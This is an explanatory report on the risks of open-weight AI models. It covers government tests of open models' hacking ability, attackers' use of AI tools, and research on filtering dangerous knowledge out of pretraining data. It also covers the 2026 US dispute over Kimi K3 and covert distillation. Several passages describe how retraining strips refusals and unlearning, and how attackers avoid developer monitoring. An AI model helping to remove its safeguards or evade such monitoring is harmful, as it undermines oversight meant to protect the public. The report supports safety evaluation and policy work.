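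The software around a model can also improve. Wallace and colleagues gave their model a basic browser and terminal, and they cite research in which systems that track progress and assign subtasks got better results. Such software might correct faults like poor time management and giving up too soon. If so, a model that failed OpenAI's hacking tests in 2025 could do better in 2026 with the same weights.

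Some attackers have more resources than the hypothetical one in OpenAI's test. A state's intelligence service could collect better data than the OpenAI team, whose hacking data included no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The assumption that the attacker could not train a model equal to gpt-oss also looks doubtful on cost alone. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about $6 million, within the budget the researchers allowed. But an attacker with that budget would lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

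Most of the biology tests also use harmless tasks as stand-ins for weapons work. They measure whether a model can help with difficult laboratory steps, and nobody knows exactly how a higher score changes a novice's chance of making a weapon.

Comparing each new model only with the best open model available can hide a rise in total risk, however good the testing is. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 times in 100 with the best open model, and a developer releases a model that raises this to 11. The marginal risk is one in 100, which might well be acceptable. If nine more developers then each release a model that adds another point, each can truthfully report the same small figure, but the attack now succeeds 20 times in 100. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress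 continued at the same pace.

### How open models have done since

By 2026, the models OpenAI had used for comparison were out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, the base for Cursor's Composer 2, in late January. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found K2.5 competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those two closed models were at most about two months old when K2.5 was released.

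Government testers have since published more systematic comparisons. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks. Eighteen suited people with technical training but little security experience, and eight usually required more than ten years in the field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

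AISI also ran both models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when new. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open model, but understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was.

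The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. However, its networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which could have made the models look more capable.

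On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, days before Moonshot's announced release date for the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test called ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

In December AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had launched in October and released as open weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The US government had made Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and one other model in June. Five months later, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that did about as well on these networks. AISI did not need to retrain or trick Kimi K3.1 Pro, because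 it refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

Closed models had become more capable by then. AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, which was presumably also Zero Energy.

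Figures from AISI and Epoch AI help put these results in context. In an earlier report on AI trends, AISI used outside data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI keeps one index of general ability and another for security work. Barry gives the latest result from the security index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | What it compares | Leading open model | Gap |
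|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Security tasks | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, trends report | General performance | – | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Centre for Future Generations | General ability | – | About 3 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Security tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Security index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
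| AISI, December 2026 | Three harder simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months to its launch, 5 to its weights |

The figure in the last row comes from the two models' release dates. AISI says only that the gap has "broadly held" since July. The measures differ by a few months, partly because they test different things, but none shows open models more than ten months behind.

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the models people can download may become much more capable. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen in two closed models, and open models have now begun to follow. A developer that repeated OpenAI's test today would compare its model with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could release a model far more capable than gpt-oss and still report a small marginal risk.

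All the recent tests in the table that name a model concern hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its July results. In biology, AISI's trends report found that the best models, open or closed, had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The retrained gpt-oss had still fallen short in this area, on debugging protocols. It is much less clear how closely open models have followed the best models in biology. Developers may be able to slow open models' progress there by keeping dangerous knowledge out of base models.

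### What attackers have actually used

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would make intrusions by familiar methods more frequent and more damaging up to 2027. It was almost certain that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and thought capable open releases would probably make it easier to build AI tools for attacks.

In November 2026 the NCSC reported something close to that. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warns about software in which AI agents carry out attacks largely by themselves. Security professionals designed these programs to test their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as having seen the rise since September. The agency attributes the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of such software "combined with cheap,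 capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply closed models to people who could not, or would rather not, open an account in their own name.

The NCSC gives no figures for how many attackers use open weights and how many use resold access, and Martin's account of the warning does not mention gpt-oss or any other model by name. If open models were unavailable, some attackers would presumably use resellers instead, so their attacks would not count towards the marginal risk of open weights. Others might find resold access too expensive or unreliable. Without knowing how many attackers are in each group, nobody can say how much of the rise is due to open releases.

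The attackers' tools gave them speed, persistence and low cost. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and according to the NCSC the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. OpenAI's researchers had expected the worst harm to come from skilled attackers using AI to expand their operations, but they mostly tested whether the model could solve a problem at all. A model can make existing attacks much more common even if it makes no new ones possible.

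Their assumption that needing hundreds of attempts would deter attackers who wanted to go unnoticed also looks weaker. The NCSC describes the new attacks as noisy and easy to detect, yet they increased. Many victims were probably not watching closely enough to notice them.

Other evidence about who uses which models is patchy. Rapid7, a security company, describes a criminal market that sells open-weight models alongside stolen accounts and hijacked API keys. Some of these services are useful to criminals, while others just repackage public models at inflated prices. The Centre for Future Generations reports that thousands of copies of advanced models with their safety training removed are available on Hugging Face, but we can't infer from this who downloads them or why. Defenders sometimes need less restricted models too, as Hugging Face's own staff did in July.

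The best-documented cases of misuse involve closed models, because their developers can monitor how people use them. Anthropic can see when someone misuses Claude, and has reported that a state-sponsored group turned its coding tool into an automatic attack system. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own machine in the same way, and Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that skilled attackers may choose open models for this reason. A count of published cases will therefore understate the misuse of open-weight models, perhaps badly.

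Timing doesn't settle the matter either. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes officials as saying on 3 November that software companies are finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts have not yet seen exploitation rise to match. Three weeks later the NCSC dated its marked rise to September, perhaps because incident reports had taken time to arrive. Capable open models, better attack software and stronger closed models all spread during the same months.

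Defenders have also gained from AI. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough. His forecast casts doubt on the assumption behind Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate in 2024.

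The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. Organisations have some time to adopt it because open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model that can break into a network like Zero Energy will probably be available to download in the first half of 2027.

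## Base models trained without dangerous knowledge

A developer that publishes weights gives up every defence that runs outside the model, and OpenAI's own tests on gpt-oss showed that retraining can remove the refusals inside it. The knowledge the model gained in pretraining remains. If a base model had never learned much about biological weapons, the developer would have less to fear from buyers retraining it as they liked. Researchers have tried two main ways of building such a model. One is to leave the dangerous text out of the training data. The other is to train on that text but confine what the model learns from it to parts that the developer can delete before release.

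### Why removing knowledge afterwards rarely lasts

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it could still answer. Unlearning trains a finished model further to make it perform badly on a chosen subject. One standard method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it processes text on that subject and keeps them close to their original values for other text. Another, circuit breaking, trains low-rank adapters to disrupt the model's processing of harmful material.

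These methods alter weights that also support ordinary knowledge, and they tend to suppress information without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a few hundred training steps (updates of the weights) or fewer undid such protections. Fine-tuning can also undo them when no one is attacking the model. Models protected by circuit breaking soon lost that protection when the team fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles.

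### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, studied whether a model trained without text about biological threats would take longer to learn about them. As a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, they used the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test.

The researchers first had a language model extract telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project. Software then searched more than 400 million documents for these terms. About nine in ten contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then identify which of the rest were about the target subject. The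 classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the main stage of training they used the bluntest filter, which dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4 per cent of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of a shorter final stage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the classifier's precision as 44 per cent at 98 per cent recall, meaning that it caught nearly all the target documents, but more than half of those it flagged were about something else.

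Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking reduced scores further. The team found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension from filtering.

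### How long the effect lasted

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored none of the missing knowledge, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of each model's pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not a very large amount. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text is the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests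 cost over $200,000 to make and a truly dangerous collection should be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need, or of what quality.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt, even if it never learned that information in training. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together. However, no combination withstood retraining and supplied text at once. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is reassuring for a model of this size, but less so for one that understands the document better than the person reading it.

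### What later experiments found

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to the random baseline, while preserving useful abilities.

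In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They removed medical content as a safe substitute for dangerous material and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was about a 30th. The models could also learn to decline medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse it.

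Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, got a less encouraging result with protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. The omission made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but left them about as good on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. By the six-operations rule, this training took at most about 0.4 per cent of the pretraining computation.

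Most of the relevant protein data is public, so it lacks the scarcity that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. Recovery took more resources for larger models, which might become a serious obstacle at much larger sizes. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

The closest case to a failed replication on a large commercial model is gpt-oss. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Yet after retraining, the model beat human experts on long answers about biological threats. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite OpenAI's tests as a case where filtering was ineffective. They suspect that the details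 of the filter matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much they removed. They read the evidence as showing that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly on niche topics or on tendencies such as toxic language.

### How modular training works

Because a filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge, a developer that wants one version for the public and another for a vaccine laboratory has to train two models. The software company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has proposed a way to get both from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

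GRAM adds small modules to every layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. They sit beside the layer's main feed-forward block, and the output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in stands for the numbers entering the layer. E₁ is the main block, which is always on, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off.

When the training text is general, the software updates the general weights. When the text is about virology, it turns on the virology module and always updates it. In the main experiment, the software also updated the general weights on about half of the virology batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing them as frozen. Freezing them more often isolates virology knowledge better but leaves the model less competent in virology, even with the module on. After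 training, the developer can delete the module, which removes most of what the model learned from the virology text.

#### What the tests showed

Roland and colleagues began with a tiny model trained on children's stories, then trained one with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers. Its four separable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of training data, compared with 16 billion for general text. Finally, they trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

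Each model's score is its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. A score of 1 means the model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches one halfway through training. On real data, deleting a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject, and general performance barely changed. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model.

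GRAM showed its clearest advantage over filtering when the team removed the labels from half the training data, as might happen with an imperfect classifier. On the deleted subjects, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This is probably because unlabelled virology text still mostly trains the virology module, which already specialises in it. But a ratio of 0.60 still leaves considerable ability, since it means the model predicted text on the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. This is partly because general language skills carry over.

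The relative effect of filtering grew with model size, but Roland and colleagues say that, in absolute terms, bigger models are still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones. This may help explain why filtering can look more effective on larger models in research papers and still disappoint in a model as capable as gpt-oss.

GRAM resisted deliberate retraining about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a 600th of what *Deep Ignorance* used. Roland and colleagues expect that retraining on more tokens would restore at least part of the dangerous knowledge. They tested the models on text prediction, not practical tasks, and they don't know whether instruction tuning would weaken the separation. That is a serious gap for a method meant for open weights, since most users want to instruction-tune a model or start from one that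 already has been.

An earlier version of the idea, by Shilov and colleagues, gives clearer evidence about durability, though only in a model of 254 million parameters. They isolated biology while training on Wikipedia, which made the model learn everything else 6 per cent less efficiently. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

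### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

GRAM has to be part of pretraining, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) offer a method for existing mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They compared how often the router chose each expert for hazardous text and for general text, and copied the experts with the largest difference in favour of hazardous text. They then trained the model so that hazardous text updated only the copies and general text only the originals. To make the public version, they deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU. Authorised users get the version with the copies in place.

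The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 per cent. "Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Original | New method, before | New method, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

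These models are much larger and more useful than those in the other experiments, and the difference from RMU is striking. However, Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. A ministry that downloads the public version does not get those experts. The comparison shows that the developer can keep training its model safely, but not what happens when a customer fine-tunes it. The instructions also excluded life-science material, so the experiment did not test whether the model could withstand a determined attacker.

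### What a legitimate adapter loses

A health ministry that uses a model to write appointment letters probably wouldn't notice that dangerous biology knowledge was missing, but its epidemiologists might. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but they left virology and medical genetics out of their general-knowledge scores because those subjects overlapped with the knowledge they were removing. In Jin and colleagues' biology tests, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the questions in a general exam but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the lost marks. Qwen3.5's overall score on that exam fell from 82.4 to 77.2. The paper's headline figure of less than three points includes only the loss from deleting the experts, not the loss from preparing the model for the deletion.

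Rathi and Radford's models show how an overly broad filter would make a model unfit for use in a hospital. They scored close to chance on medical licensing questions, and one generated the statement that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Nobody proposes to release a model like that for medical use, but the boundary between dangerous biology and useful medicine is not obvious, and the developer sets it before any ministry has seen the model.

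An agency that needs the missing knowledge can supply documents in the prompt, since filtered models can use them. This should work for looking up a laboratory procedure but less well for a problem that requires years of background reading. The agency could instead continue pretraining the model on its own archive. The computing costs little for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a public-health institute may well have the necessary papers. But anyone else with the same papers could do this just as easily, so the protection depends on how closely their owners guard them.

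Modular training could allow a third arrangement, in which everyone can download the public model and vetted agencies also receive the module. An agency could run the full model on its own machines, but it would have to ask the developer for the module, and perhaps for each new version. This would restore some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to end. A foreign agency might also need approval from the developer's government. If one recipient leaked the module, everyone with the public weights could use it, and the developer could not recall it.

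### Whether cyber skills can be separated

Dangerous knowledge is harder to filter out in security than in biology because attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as its example of a commercially valuable capability that can also be misused. A developer could leave descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but a model that can read a large program, find its errors and test a repair has already learned much of what it needs to find vulnerabilities.

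The experiments so far do not settle the question. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers, while ordinary code stayed in the general data. Jin and colleagues cut Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice security test from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent, close to chance, and it stayed there after fine-tuning. None of their general tests measured programming, so it is unknown how much less useful the model would be to a software firm. They also did not have the model attack a simulated network, as the AI Security Institute does in its tests.

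Removing security facts may not be enough to prevent hacking, since OpenAI's work on gpt-oss found that most of the model's failures at hacking had little to do with security. Developers are trying to correct faults such as poor time management so that their models can do office work and programming, and these improvements would probably help attackers too. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities that filtering may be unable to separate.

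Successfully separating dangerous knowledge from a base model would also hurt a security agency more than most users, because defenders need to study working attacks, as Hugging Face's staff did in July. The agency could fine-tune the knowledge back in from its own records, but a small firm that relies on the same public model for its defences could not.

### Which releases use these methods

Basic filtering is common. Rathi and Radford list OpenAI, Google and Meta among the developers that use it. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large sets of viral data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the large AI companies had published a precise account of what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filter worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive"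 about pretraining because of competition and copyright.

No major release is known to use modular training. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure that it ever will, although it mentioned the research in a July statement as a possible way to make open weights safer. Developers have good commercial reasons to hesitate, because they must choose which subjects to separate before an expensive training run and may discover only at the end that the separation failed.

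Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might make cautious developers more willing to release the base checkpoints that some buyers want. A developer that relies on refusals has a reason to publish only the finished model, because the base model has not been trained to refuse. Filtering protects both versions equally. It was evidently not enough to persuade OpenAI, which filtered the data for gpt-oss and still withheld the base version.

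The same tools can remove knowledge for political reasons. *Position* (2026), which warns alignment researchers against building a censor's toolkit, points out that simple keyword filters can remove specific historical events and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. A government that builds a national model on foreign weights inherits those gaps along with the gaps in dangerous knowledge. It can fill them through continued pretraining, but without a description of the filter, it must first find them by testing.

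## Kimi K3 and the American dispute over open weights

A government can't make a foreign company leave dangerous knowledge out of a model, though developers can choose to do so. American officials faced this problem in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights. Within weeks they had accused Moonshot of copying an American model, discussed restricting firms' use of Chinese open models, and drawn up a testing programme that left open models out. By December the government had barred civilian agencies from using one Chinese developer's products but had imposed no general ban, so private firms could still download, run and retrain Chinese weights.

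### What Moonshot released

Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, accepts up to a million tokens at once and sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, according to company specifications quoted by SemiAnalysis. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites three independent rankings that placed it first, second and third. Moonshot conceded that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

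Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as promised. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company also published a technical report and three pieces of its training software, which should help people who want to retrain the model. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Even compressed to this size, they slightly exceed the memory of a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

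Moonshot also tightened its licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a new condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 or anything derived from it. A large cloud company would therefore need one even to fine-tune K3 for its own help desk, while a bank of the same size would not. Seven providers were soon selling K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's prices.

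### Restrictions under discussion

Officials were considering restrictions before K3 appeared. On 8 July Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, relayed a report that the government wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese AI. A year earlier the administration had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. That rule would have hurt firms that run Chinese models through American hosts, as Airbnb does, more than firms that run them on their own machines. After K3's launch, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) described officials as leaning towards procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings, which would discourage use without forbidding it.

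The Commerce Department had also considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. The experience of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, suggests that this would not cut off American access to their models, although Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes it as effectively doing so. Z.ai is already on the list, yet Coinbase moved employees to its GLM models and Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads published weights sends it nothing. Still, a listing might frighten cautious legal departments and could complicate the agreements that K3's licence requires of large hosts.

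People drew opposite lessons from K3. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser and still co-chair of his science council, took it as a reason to regulate American developers less. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he complained about the push for federal agencies to approve models before release and wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called models like Kimi "excellent" and urged the country to embrace them, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration supported open models but would not tolerate intellectual property theft.

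### The distillation charge

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop K3. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. DW reports that he said Moonshot had an internal system for switching between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, and that it had probably trained on the chips in Thailand. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that the Commerce Department was already investigating Chinese firms' access to such chips. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was common in both countries (translated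 in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

Anthropic had made a more detailed accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. DW puts Moonshot's share at over 3.4 million exchanges.

It is unclear how much this contributed to K3. Fable was on general sale for three days in June, before the government made Anthropic withdraw it, and for about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3. Pretraining a model of K3's size normally takes months, so unless Moonshot had access to Fable earlier, Fable's answers can have shaped only the last stages of training. Older Claude models were available for longer. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total was 3.4 billion tokens, less than a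 ten-thousandth of what Thinking Machines used to pretrain Inkling. That is far too little to pretrain a base model but plenty to fine-tune one. For comparison, AI Singapore used 16.8 million instruction pairs for its third SEA-LION models.

Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, as doubting that K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation", and reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated. Ball's opinion carries some weight because OpenAI has accused Chinese firms of distilling its models. If Kratsios was right about the chips, they may explain more of K3's quality than Fable does.

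In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA widened the charge in a joint advisory, accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. The figures cover six companies and nearly two years, so they don't show how much any one model gained.

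Nobody in the American dispute wanted to outlaw all distillation. Kratsios wrote that it "plays a vital role" when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models (Quartz, 2026), but he objected to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. The distinction matters to adopters because a rule against all distillation would also cover national projects such as SEA-LION, which distilled Nvidia's models with Nvidia's help.

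Developers of closed models can also defend themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic tried to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from altering the conversation history they send back to the model.

### The letter of 24 July

Two days after Kratsios's accusation, technology companies led by Huang published an open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, when Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported dozens of other signatories. A version from August lists 273 organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX, as well as companies that mainly use AI, such as DoorDash, Uber and Siemens. Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab are not on the list, although Thinking Machines Lab had just released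 Inkling.

The signatories argue that organisations should pay for a frontier model only when a task needs one, and use cheaper specialised models for the rest. The figures from OpenRouter and Vercel suggest that many customers already do. The signatories also argue that open weights create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as among model developers. K3 is a mixed example of this, because it put pressure on American prices but its licence gives Moonshot a say over which large companies may sell it.

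The signatories' argument about control largely matches the reasons governments and firms give for wanting to hold the weights. The signatories also argue that customers should own the knowledge they build up by using AI, a point Palantir made in its complaint about closed models.

On security, they admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since those models can be breached or misused too.

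The signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not mention China, although Chinese models had prompted the dispute. The omission probably made the letter easier to sign, but it leaves unclear whether all 273 signatories would object to a measure aimed only at Moonshot or DeepSeek.

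### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day K3's weights came out. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei argues that a ban would mainly restrict law-abiding American businesses rather than the people and governments he fears. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, whether or not American businesses use a published one. A lesser fear is that criminals or terrorists will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open weights do increase that risk, but that a ban on American businesses using them would stop few of these people.

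Anthropic wants three other measures. The first is to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop smuggling. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which Amodei thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but not ahead of them. The third is to require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

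The testing proposal would affect open developers most, because a government that can require a test can presumably also delay a release that fails it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to work, which is a large condition. If American developers had to submit to tests and Moonshot did not, American customers could download Moonshot's model instead.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

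### Whether open access favours defenders

In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after closed models' guardrails had hindered its investigation. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open models. Uren quotes the company as saying that it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

A closed provider could have met part of this need by giving trusted investigators a less restricted model. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes already give leading security firms and researchers such access so they can find faults in widely used software. But such programmes reach far fewer organisations than a public download, and a company under attack may not have time to apply.

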